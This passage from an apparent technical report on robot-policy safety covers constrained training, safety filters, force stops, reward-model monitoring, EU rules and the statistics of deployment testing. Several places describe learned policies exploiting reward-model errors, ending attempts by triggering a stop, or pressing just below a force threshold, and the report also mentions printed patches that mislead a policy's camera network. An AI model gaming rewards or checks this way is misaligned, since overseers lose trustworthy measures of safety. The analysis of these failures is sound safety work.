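advantage = reward advantage − η × cost advantage

The multiplier η rises when the group's average cost is above 0.2 and falls when it is below. Costs are compared within a group, so if all 16 attempts are equally dangerous, each has a cost advantage of zero. Raising η doesn't help then, because there is no safer attempt to favour.

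The adjustable multiplier doesn't remove the need to choose a good penalty either. On one simulated task, starting the multiplier η at 0.2 gave a 58% rate of safe success, compared with 38% at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6. Training used only 20 to 100 updates, and η can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a multiplier that starts at 0.6 would still be at least 0.4 after 20 updates.

SafeDojo's developers also tested it on real Franka arms with a box in the way. They ran each method ten times on each of five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks.

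| Training | Successes in 50 trials | Successes without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
| PPO, task reward only | 18 | 7 |
| WoVR (a world model, task reward only) | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

WoVR, which rewards success alone, more than tripled the number of successes, but the robot touched the box in 22 of those 33. It touched the box in only 2 of 20 successes with SafeVLA and 3 of 38 with SafeDojo. These two methods look about equally safe when they succeed, so SafeDojo's large lead in safe successes, 70% to 36%, comes mostly from succeeding more often.

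These are among the few real-robot results for constrained training, and they are encouraging. But 3 in 38 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 21%, and the results don't show how often the robot touched the box in failed trials. The tests also used a box rather than a person as the obstacle, and counted every contact equally, regardless of force.

All the collision examples came from simulation. SafeDojo's developers adapted it to the real arms using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. They note that keeping the predicted cost below the limit in the world model does not show that the robot will stay below it in deployment.

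### Do learned safety costs have the same blind spots?

Reward models often miss unsafe behaviour, and a safety cost learned from the same kind of video can miss it too. The limit then gives false reassurance. If the cost model misses two-thirds of the fast policy's collisions, its true collision rate of 3% looks like 1%, which is within the limit, so the multiplier doesn't rise. If the model always misses the same kind of collision, such as one hidden behind the gripper, training can also make that kind more common, just as a policy exploits errors in its reward.

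False alarms have the opposite effect. If the cost model wrongly reports a collision in 2% of harmless attempts, no policy that does the task normally can meet a 1% limit. The multiplier keeps rising until the robot avoids whatever triggers the alarms, which might mean avoiding the task.

The evidence on how well these models detect danger is mixed. In 160 test scenes from ShieldVLA's coloured-ball task, Tayal and Nambi checked whether the VLM scored unsafe scenes as more dangerous than safe ones before any contact. The best version had an *AUROC* of 0.608, meaning it ranked a random unsafe scene above a random safe one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, training with its scores made the policy safer. Replacing the VLM with a smaller one that was no better than chance on the original five questions raised the average cost only from 6.90 to 7.59, possibly because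 the safety estimate learns mainly from frames in which the danger is obvious and extends what it learns to earlier frames.

SafeDojo's contact network did much better, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 on predicted video it hadn't trained on. The tests aren't directly comparable, but the network had two advantages: half of its training recordings contained collisions, and it received the robot's next movements as well as the scene. SafeDojo doesn't report the network's accuracy on the real arms.

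Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP, an older network that measures how well an image matches a text, could warn of crashes. They compared each frame with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", but the scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision. Adding CLIP's scores to training reduced the share of very costly drives on the hard setting from 31.6% to 19.4%, but raised it on the easy setting from 14.0% to 32.7%. Part of the improvement on the hard setting may have come from cars that barely drove, since the share of drives with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. A low safety cost is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

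However, because the safety cost is separate from the reward, a developer can take it from a force sensor instead of video, even if a VLM supplies the reward. ShieldVLA's tests suggest that this would lower both the cost and the success rate. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the VLM's scores with a plain collision signal, average cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80 on the coloured-ball task and from 3.50 to 1.20 with the Franka arm. Success also fell, from 54% to 31% and from 45% to 25%, because the signal didn't indicate how close the robot was to a collision.

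## What must protect people if the policy fails?

If the policy fails, people depend on safeguards that keep the robot away from them, limit its speed and force, or stop it. Constrained training makes dangerous movements rarer but can't block those the policy still makes. A separate safeguard can block them if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the policy. Some newer safeguards might, because they rely on learned models to find obstacles. In simulated tests of two of them, between a fifth and a third of attempts still ended in a collision.

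### Fences, limits, stops and supervisors

A fence protects people however badly the policy behaves, as long as the robot can't reach over it or throw anything past it. But a fence can't protect someone doing a task like Humanoid's bottle handover, where the person has to stand within the robot's reach.

Without a fence, sensors can slow or stop the robot when someone comes near. How early the sensors must react depends on how long the robot takes to stop. If someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time. An arm moving at 0.4 m/s could close another 0.2 m at most, so the robot must start reacting while the person is still at least a metre away.

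Where contact is likely, the robot's controller can cap the force and speed of the joints. These caps apply regardless of the policy's output, but they reduce throughput. A cap low enough for work beside people could cancel much of the speed that Humanoid's robots gained through practice.

A supervisor can press a stop button or take over the controls, which works well when a robot is stuck but badly when it is about to hit someone. If the supervisor takes a second to react, an arm moving at 0.4 m/s travels 40 cm. Supervision also gets harder as the policy improves, because a person watching a robot that fails once every 3.5 hours has almost nothing to do between failures.

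Automatic safeguards can be too slow as well. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct intervention may have no effect if it takes too long to compute. It also lists attacks on policies, including printed patches that mislead the network when they appear in the camera's view. The same patch could mislead a safeguard that uses the policy's own camera and network, but not a fence or a force limit.

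### A stop triggered by force

During practice, Humanoid relies partly on *compliance*, meaning that the arm gives way when it meets unexpected resistance, which reduces the force. Once a joint reaches the end of its travel, it can't give way any further, and the force goes straight into the robot's structure. A stiffer arm would stay further from the ends of its range but absorb less of each impact.

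Humanoid therefore added a force stop that works independently of compliance. When a wrist sensor measures a load above a threshold, the robot halts and runs its recent commands backwards to pull the arm away quickly.

The stop also ends the attempt, which is how the policy learns to avoid triggering it. Suppose a success is worth 1 point and the value function estimates the expected reward at 0.9 just before the arm presses too hard on the rim of a tote. The stop reduces this to 0, so the movement gets an advantage of about −0.9 and training makes it less likely. This is consistent with the decline in stops that Humanoid saw over a training run. The company argues that imitation could not have taught this, because a policy that only imitates can at best react to force it is already applying.

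The policy learns less from a stop when the attempt is already going badly. If the value function gives only 0.1 before the impact, the policy loses only 0.1 when it is stopped. Humanoid also subtracts points for errors such as a missed grasp, so when expected penalties outweigh expected successes, a policy could in principle gain by hitting something and ending the attempt. A separate penalty for triggering the stop would remove this incentive.

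The policy also receives no penalty for pressing just below the threshold. It might trigger the stop less often because it has become gentler, or because it has learned to stay just below the threshold. Recording the peak force in each attempt would distinguish the two.

Humanoid presents the stop as a way to prevent hardware from breaking, but a force threshold that protects a gearbox may be far too high to protect a person's hand. A wrist sensor may also miss a collision at the elbow. The robot retreats along a path that was clear a moment earlier, but someone may have moved into it since. The stop's advantage is that it relies on measured force rather than a network's interpretation of an image, so it works even when the gripper hides the point of contact. Its main limitation is that it triggers only after the robot has hit something.

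### Slowing down before contact

A safety filter can act earlier. One common kind uses a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an arm that has to stay at least 0.3 m from a person, h can simply be the distance minus 0.3 m. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast the margin h is changing and α is the *gain*, which sets how quickly the arm may use up the margin. If the policy's action meets this condition, the filter leaves it alone. If not, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the filter picks the allowed action that is closest to the one the policy proposed.

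Suppose the arm is 0.5 m from the person and the gain is 2 per second. The margin is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 m, so the arm may approach at no more than 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.4 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Margin | Fastest allowed approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

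The filter changes only the arm's movement towards the person. If the policy also commands sideways movement at 0.3 m/s, the arm still moves sideways at that speed. A higher gain makes the arm brake later. With a gain of 10 per second, it could keep approaching at 0.8 m/s until it was 0.38 m from the person.

If the arm always moves at the fastest allowed speed, the margin shrinks by the same proportion in each equal period of time and never quite reaches zero. The mathematical guarantee is based on this, but it holds only if the filter updates often enough. If the filter set the speed to 0.4 m/s and then did not update for 0.6 seconds, the arm would travel 0.24 m and end up 4 cm past the limit. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantee approximately holds for a controller that works in steps, and that the error becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. The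 paper gives 0.01 seconds as a typical upper limit for the steps in the kind of simulation it uses.

The filter must also account for the person's motion. In the example above, the margin may shrink by at most 0.4 m/s, so if a hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm has to back away at at least 0.1 m/s. The simple formula also assumes that the arm reaches its commanded speed immediately. A heavy arm that needs time to brake requires a function that includes its speed as well as its position.

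### Finding the obstacle

The arithmetic is easy once the filter has the distance to an obstacle, but a robot with cameras has to work out that distance and decide what counts as an obstacle. A robot clearing a table must touch the plates, so a filter that kept it away from everything would stop it doing its job.

*VLSA* describes a system called AEGIS that uses a VLM for this decision. The VLM reads the instruction, looks at an image of the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. AEGIS drops the 20% of points furthest from the centre as likely errors, then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the main cluster of the remaining points. It puts another ellipsoid around the gripper, and the filter keeps the two apart.

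The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object or in the robot's path. Across 1,600 attempts, π0.5 avoided collisions 17.1% of the time without the filter and 68.9% with it. When the robot could move its gripper but not turn it, the figures were 18.7% and 77.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5% with full movement, partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in a position that is rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy may then behave erratically.

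AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet robots using it still collided in 22% to 31% of attempts. The proof assumes that the VLM has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to errors in identifying or enclosing the obstacle, including cases where cleaning up the points made it look too small. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm, such as the elbow, can still hit something. *VLSA* reports that the robot avoided the obstacles in real-world tests of two tasks on a Franka arm, but gives no collision rates for them.

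A VLM is too slow to run at every step, so AEGIS identifies the obstacle once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the VLM with a signal from inside the policy. A VLA contains many *attention heads*, parts of the network that weight some areas of the image more heavily than others. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to handle. Their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most attention, the filter treats everything in the scene as an obstacle, and if it can't find a safe action, it stops the arm.

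Reading the attention head takes less than a millisecond, but tracking the objects takes much longer, and the whole system takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. Park and colleagues compared the system on SafeLIBERO with a filter that gets the obstacle's true shape and position from the simulator at the start but never updates them. They also added an obstacle that moves for 1.5 seconds. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

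| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Safe successes, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe successes, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once, at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Attention-guided, updated at every step | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

A filter that locates the obstacle only once is almost useless when the obstacle moves, as people do. Even with perfect information about a stationary obstacle, the simpler filter allowed collisions in 21% of attempts, so better perception of a single object would not be enough. Many of these collisions probably involved the rest of the arm or objects that the filter didn't model.

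The attention-guided filter also depends partly on the policy attending to the right object. If the policy focuses on the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. In 80 attempts at long tasks, Park and colleagues found that early attention to the correct target was usually weaker in the attempts that later failed. The filter therefore tends to get a worse signal in the attempts where it is most needed. Treating every object as an obstacle helps when attention is spread out, but not when the policy focuses strongly on the wrong object.

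The same filter passes the gripper's open and close commands through unchanged, so it does not prevent a crushing grip. Park and colleagues describe their function as a practical safety margin, not a formal proof that the robot won't collide. They tested it only in simulation.

### Training with the filter and then removing it

Yang and colleagues use a barrier function during training so that the robot can work without one later. They argue that a filter takes computing power and that noisy sensor readings make it hard to use on a real humanoid. In simulation, the filter corrects each unsafe action before the robot carries it out. The policy also loses points for proposing it:

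penalty = min(allowed speed − proposed speed, 0) + exp(−(difference from the safe action)²/σ²) − 1

This form of the first term applies to movement straight towards an obstacle. In the example above, the policy proposes 0.8 m/s where the limit is 0.4 m/s, which subtracts 0.4 points. The proposal also differs from the safe action by 0.4 m/s, which subtracts another 0.47 points when σ = 0.5, so the total is −0.87 before weighting. The policy can avoid the penalty only by proposing a safe action itself.

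A test of the idea used 1,000 random layouts of a simple simulation in which a disc has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

| What training included | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but not the penalty did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without a filter. This makes sense, because the filter had prevented nearly all the collisions the policy could have learned from. Adding the penalty fixed most of the problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

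Most of the learned safety seems to come from the penalty. With no filter running, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did only 0.8 points better than the one trained with the penalty alone, which could easily be chance. The gap was more convincing when random disturbances affected the movements (91.7% versus 87.6%).

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk around obstacles and climb stairs. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when it was commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high. These walking demonstrations are impressive, but they don't involve arms working near people.

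Training with a filter is a good way to get a policy that needs fewer corrections. But a developer who then removes the filter loses its protection, and the robot again depends entirely on the policy. Keeping the filter gave the best result in the simulation.

### A reward model as an alarm

Barrier functions and force stops don't detect that a robot has dropped a plate or is stuck. A reward model might, because a progress score that falls or stops rising suggests that something has gone wrong.

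Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on 100 attempts by a Franka arm at seven tasks. Seventy of the attempts failed. In half of the failures, the robot did something irreversible, such as dropping or spilling an object, and in the other half it stalled or stopped too early. Robometer's F1 score averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana.

A factory can't work out from an F1 score of 0.81 how many failures would go unnoticed. If the score measures how well the alarm detects failures, an alarm that always went off would score about 0.82 on a set with 70% failures. The paper may instead measure how well the models recognise successes. That would fit the results of another model, VLAC, which was too quick to report failures and scored 0 on five of the seven tasks.

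As in training, false reports of failure matter more once a robot is reliable. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of failures and also goes off in 10% of successes. On a set like this one, 63 of its 66 alarms would be real. If a robot made 2,000 attempts a day and succeeded in 98% of them, the same alarm would catch 36 of the 40 failures but also interrupt 196 successes. About five in six alarms would be false, and a supervisor would soon start to ignore them.

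The alarm also comes too late to prevent the harm that triggers it. A score that falls when a plate drops can stop the robot from continuing to work among the broken pieces, but it can't save the plate. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used reward models for robot practice, they calculated the rewards in the background so that the robot didn't have to wait for them. An emergency stop can't wait for that calculation, because an arm moving at 0.4 m/s travels 4 cm in a tenth of a second.

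Robometer also works from video alone, and its developers did not train it to recognise dangerous situations. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels. For now, an alarm like this is better suited to calling for help when a task has failed than to protecting people from injury.

### One model for both training and monitoring

If the reward model that trained a policy is also used to monitor it, the policy's remaining failures are likely to be the ones the model misses. Developers may be tempted to reuse the model this way because it is already set up for the task.

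Training a policy with a reward model can increase the share of failures that the model misses, even if the policy never learns to exploit the model. Suppose a policy fails 100 times and the reward model detects 90 of those failures. Training eliminates 80 of the 90 but none of the 10 that the model scored as successes. The robot now fails only 20 times, but the model misses half of those failures instead of a tenth. Reward hacking would make this worse by adding new failures that the model scores too highly.

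If RoboReward had been used as a monitor in two robot tasks, it would have reported many failures as successes. While a robot was learning to take a bowl out of a dish rack, RoboReward reported success 51 times, and 45 of those reports were false. When the task was to put corn in a pot, it often gave the maximum score when the corn had landed beside the pot, and the trained policy continued to drop corn into various parts of the rack.

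All 18 of Robometer's reports of success during the bowl practice were correct. It is clearly the better choice for that task, but an alarm based on its scores would still have had little chance of catching the wrong-drawer failures that training on those scores made more common. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues don't report testing Robometer as an alarm for policies trained on its scores.

A second reward model may share the first one's mistakes, so a different kind of signal is probably a better check. It could come from a scale under the tub that detects whether a plate has arrived, or from the force sensor at the robot's wrist.

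### What standards and EU law require

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for its installation at a workplace. The 2025 edition also includes guidance, previously published separately, on robots that share a workspace with people. Many of its requirements concern *safety functions*, such as stopping the robot, limiting its speed or keeping it a set distance from people. These functions must be dependable even when components fail, whether an engineer programmed the robot's movements or a network learned them. So a company can, in principle, install a policy whose behavior nobody can fully predict, as long as the robot's safety functions meet the standard.

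Humanoids that balance on two legs need additional rules, because cutting the power in an emergency can make them fall on someone. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a machine whose behaviour evolves to stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and learning must not change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. Software that performs a safety function must also allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded.

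The rules are stricter when machine learning itself provides a safety function. If the behaviour of such a system is fully or partly "self-evolving", an independent body has to assess it before sale. It is debatable whether this term covers a network that stays frozen after training. A VLM that chooses which obstacle to avoid is much more likely to raise this question than a circuit that compares a force reading with a fixed number. Manufacturers therefore have both a legal and a technical reason to keep learned models out of their safety functions.

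The original AI Act of 2024 classed AI safety components in machinery as high-risk if the machinery rules required an independent assessment. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers need to check the amended text to see which duties apply to machinery and from when.

The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards that could arise as the machine evolves in the way the manufacturer intends, including through learning after sale. Humanoid plans to let its robots keep learning at customers' sites. To sell them in the EU, it would have to assess that learning in advance and make sure it couldn't alter the force stop or the speed limits in a dangerous way.

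A change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a *substantial modification* if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A warehouse could take on these obligations by retraining a tote-lifting robot to hand knives to its staff.

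## How much testing would justify deployment?

A developer needs about 3,000 consecutive successful runs to show with 95% confidence that a robot completes its task at least 99.9% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it injures someone less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without an injury. The first test takes a day or two of robot time, but the second would take one robot more than a year and would expose people to the risk being measured. Evidence of safety therefore has to come mostly from staged hazards and tests of the safeguards.

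### What a handful of trials can show

A success rate measured in a test is only an estimate of the robot's true rate. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of tests. The exact method for counts of successes and failures is called Clopper–Pearson. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 20 trials, the lower limit is the success rate p at which a perfect run would have a 2.5% chance, so p²⁰ = 0.025. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives this limit as 83.2%.

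| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 90% of 70 | 80% to 96% |
| 90% of 1,030 | 88% to 92% |

NVIDIA gives the last two intervals in an article on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, and adds that most published benchmarks run too few trials to compare two policies. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), tests of robot arms often use only 10 to 60 trials. Humanoid's 98.9% success rate for lifting totes could come from as few as 87 trials, in which case the true rate might be as low as 94%.

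Comparing two policies can take hundreds of trials. *Physical AI* gives a figure of about 356 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% success rate and a 70% one. Graded scores can greatly reduce this number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which establishing a gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. Graded scores are useful for choosing between policies during development, but a customer still needs the success rate, because a robot that carries a plate 95% of the way and then drops it can score well despite failing the task.

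A policy that succeeds in every trial can still have a substantial failure rate. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs on 20 tasks, with 25 trials for each policy and task. On three tasks for a two-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded every time, and its reported success rate was 100% with a standard error of zero. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero whenever the observed success rate, p, is 1, however many trials, n, were run. After 25 successes in 25 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 11%.

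### Three divided by n

When a test produces no failures, a simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes 3,000. (The limit of 83.2% above is slightly stricter because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.)

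A failure during the test doesn't rule out 99.9%, but it makes the test longer.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show at least 99.9% success |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The developer has to choose the length of the test in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks, because extending a test until the results look good makes a false pass more likely.

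The robot also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a robot would have to fail no more than about once in 28,500 attempts.

The tote-lifting robot handles 279 totes an hour. At that speed, 3,000 trials take about 11 hours, and three million take almost 450 days of continuous running. One injury per million cycles is also not an especially strict standard. At that rate, a robot that makes 2,000 attempts a day would injure someone about every 500 days, and a fleet of a hundred would injure someone about every five days.

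### When 3,000 trials are really two

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

Suppose that on one day in 50, low sunlight blinds the camera and the robot fails half of its attempts. Its average failure rate is then 1%, ten times the target. A developer who runs all 3,000 trials over two days has a 96% chance of missing the bad day and concluding that the robot has reached 99.9%. Trials on the same day share the same light, so the 3,000 trials amount to only two independent tests for this problem.

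The developer can apply the rule to days instead of trials. Showing that fewer than 2% of days are bad takes about 150 days without a bad one, or fewer days at several sites whose conditions vary independently. Spreading the same 3,000 trials over more days, robots and batches of totes takes little extra robot time, and the developer learns far more from them.

### Comparing policies on the same day

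The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but in real workplaces they change over time. In the Humanoid run where the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so anyone comparing only the start and end of the run would have wrongly attributed the increase to training.

The solution is a *concurrent comparison*, in which the old and new policies take turns under the same conditions throughout the test. If the light improves or the totes get easier to grip, both policies benefit.

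Running the old policy on 10% of attempts, as Humanoid does, is enough for monitoring, but an even split is better for a final comparison. With 1,000 attempts and success rates around 75%, a 90/10 split measures the difference in success rate to within about 9 percentage points, and a 50/50 split to within about 5.

A concurrent comparison shows only that the new policy is better than the old one. If conditions were unusually easy during the test, both measured success rates will be too high, and the new policy may fall short of 99.9% when conditions get harder. A developer needs to compare the policies on the same days and include the worst days the robot will face.

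### Evaluators who don't know which policy they are watching

An evaluator who knows which policy is new may also bias the results, by placing the cup a little more conveniently for it or scoring unclear attempts in its favor. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by keeping the policies anonymous. A central server picks two at random and gives the evaluator, at one of seven universities, only their network addresses. The evaluator runs them one right after the other from closely matched starting positions, gives each attempt a progress score and says which policy did better.

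Many such comparisons produce a ranking. In the standard method, each policy has an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is 1/(1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)). Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of the task, since it is hard to tell which of two policies is better when both fail a very hard task.

Evaluators made 612 blind comparisons, each between two of seven policies on one task. To check the resulting ranking, they also had the other five policies attempt each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this full ranking than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. The conventional test was at a disadvantage, because the full ranking used the same tasks and scenes as the blind comparisons. The result still supports testing in many places if the robot will work in many places.

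*RoboColosseum* extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, with paid full-time operators. Its results show that a good result in one setting may be weak evidence of performance in another. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves, the rankings from each half agreed on a given pair of policies about 85% of the time for two kinds of robot, but only 59% for the small SO-101 arm, where chance would give 50%. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was the worst of the five VLAs before task-specific training and the best after it. Success rates also fell from 31% on tasks that people rated easy to 0.4% on the hardest.

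These methods were designed to rank policies, but a ranking isn't enough for a deployment decision because the best policy may still be bad. In the *RoboColosseum* tests without task-specific training, no policy exceeded 13% success in any task category. A company deploying one policy for one job should keep the blinding, the matched starting conditions and the outside evaluators, but use them to measure success and harm on that job.

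Policy owners in RoboArena run their policies on their own servers, which makes it easy to take part, but a deployment test should use a frozen copy that the owner can't alter. Atreya and colleagues also found that RoboArena's evaluators often gave two attempts the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more swiftly or confidently. Near people, the swifter attempt may be more dangerous, so evaluators in a deployment test should record contacts, drops and near misses separately from their preference.

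### A judge other than the reward model

A reward model that was used to train a policy tends to miss the failures that remain. This makes it as unreliable for scoring the final test as it is for raising an alarm, although using it to score the test could save a developer a lot of work. Tian and colleagues point out that errors in a reward model limit both how well it can train a policy and how well it can evaluate one.

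Suppose a developer first checks a reward model and finds that it labels every success and 5% of failures as successes. After training, the robot fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the model labels 50 of those failures as successes. The measured success rate is 95%, but the true rate is 90%. Correcting for the 5% error rate only lowers the estimate to 94.7%, because that error rate was measured on a different policy's failures.

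The robot's own reports can also be wrong. In Humanoid's handover tests, one of the two kinds of failure was the robot reporting a pick it had not made.

People can check the reward model by reviewing a random sample of the attempts it approved. If they review 300 and find no failures, fewer than 1% of its approvals are likely to be wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews, again with no failures. An automatic judge therefore saves little human work in the final test unless it uses a different and more dependable signal, such as a scale that weighs the tub. The reward model is still useful for finding failures quickly, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof of success.

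### What simulation can add

A simulator can run millions of attempts and include accidents that no one would stage with real people. It is also useful for looking for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. NVIDIA's RoboLab automatically records dropped objects, wrong-object grasps and gripper collisions, even when the attempt succeeds. In one example, the robot put all the plastic bottles in a bin as instructed but also put in an orange.

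Before relying on simulated success rates, a developer has to check them against reality. NVIDIA warns that a policy trained and tested in the same simulator may have memorised the setup. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. A standard statistical approach is to recreate some of the real trials in the simulator and use the differences as a correction:

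estimated real success = average of all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) in the matched trials

Suppose the robot succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 matched trials, it succeeds 95 times in simulation but 88 times in reality. Subtracting this gap of 7 percentage points from 96% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 89%.

Adding simulated trials may improve precision only slightly. If the simulator and the real robot disagree in nine of the 100 matched trials, the estimate is accurate to within about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points from the real trials alone. The simulated trials help much more if the simulator correctly predicts which individual attempts will fail, not just roughly how many.

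Simulation can't replace the 3,000 real trials either, because checking the simulator requires matched trials, in which the real and simulated robots attempt the same task. If, in n matched trials, the real robot never fails where the simulated one succeeded, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that the simulator misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 matched trials.

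### Getting to one in a million

None of these methods makes it practical to show a very low injury rate by watching robots do ordinary work. *SURE* (2026), a paper on a vision-language-action model tested on real tabletop arms, states that its success rates "do not measure operational safety or justify unsupervised use around people".

Developers can do better by splitting an injury into the steps that lead to it:

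injuries per cycle = chance that a hazard arises × chance that the policy then acts dangerously × chance that the safeguard fails

Suppose someone reaches into the robot's path once in 1,000 cycles. The developer stages this 300 times with a dummy hand and the safeguard switched off, and the policy never hits the hand. By the 3/n rule, it would do so in fewer than 1% of cases. The developer then tests the safeguard 300 times by itself, and it never fails, so its failure rate is also below 1%. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 twice gives less than one injury in ten million cycles. The developer has run 600 staged tests instead of 30 million ordinary cycles. (Both limits hold at once with at least 90% confidence.)

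The limit depends heavily on whether the policy and the safeguard fail independently. If they share a camera and sunlight blinds it, the safeguard fails whenever the policy does, so the last factor becomes 1 and the limit rises to one injury in 100,000 cycles. This is a strong practical reason to use safeguards with force sensors or separate scanners, and the multiplication can account for them.

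The developer also has to test the safeguard in dangerous situations, which a good policy rarely creates. A simple solution is to replace the policy with a program that drives the arm at the dummy at full speed, from many directions, in poor light and with the dummy partly hidden. If the safeguard stops the arm every time, the developer has evidence that doesn't depend on the policy. This matters because, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains, imitation learning doesn't enforce safety while the robot is working, so even a well-trained VLA can't guarantee it.

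The calculation covers only the hazards on the developer's list. Developers can extend the list using *SafeStage* (2026), which divides a task's hazards into those before, during and after the robot handles an object. This division is useful because a robot can finish without a collision and still leave a knife at the edge of a table. The benchmark tests four policies with three versions of each instruction: the ordinary one, one with a general reminder to be safe, and one that mentions the specific hazard. A deployment test should include the ordinary version, because a worker who asks for a box won't list everything that could go wrong.

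### From the test bench to the shop floor

Reward errors need a separate audit because an average can hide the worst ones. Suppose a reward model approves 50 of 1,000 bad attempts, or 5%. Those 50 might consist of 27 of the 900 harmless failures, 18 of the 90 attempts that damaged something, and 5 of the 10 in which the arm hit a person-sized dummy. The model would then be approving half of the most serious cases, but ten cases are too few to measure that rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%), so the developer would have to stage more of them.

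Once the robot has passed its tests, the developer can release it in stages. RoboArena already does something similar on a small scale. Before a new policy goes to the other universities, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene. *RoboColosseum* let its evaluators end any attempt that risked damage, and stopped two whole evaluations for safety, one after a single trial and the other after nine. Both evaluations appear in the results as 0% success with a note. The individual attempts that evaluators ended count as ordinary failures, which is reasonable for a ranking but would hide from a safety assessor which failures risked damage.

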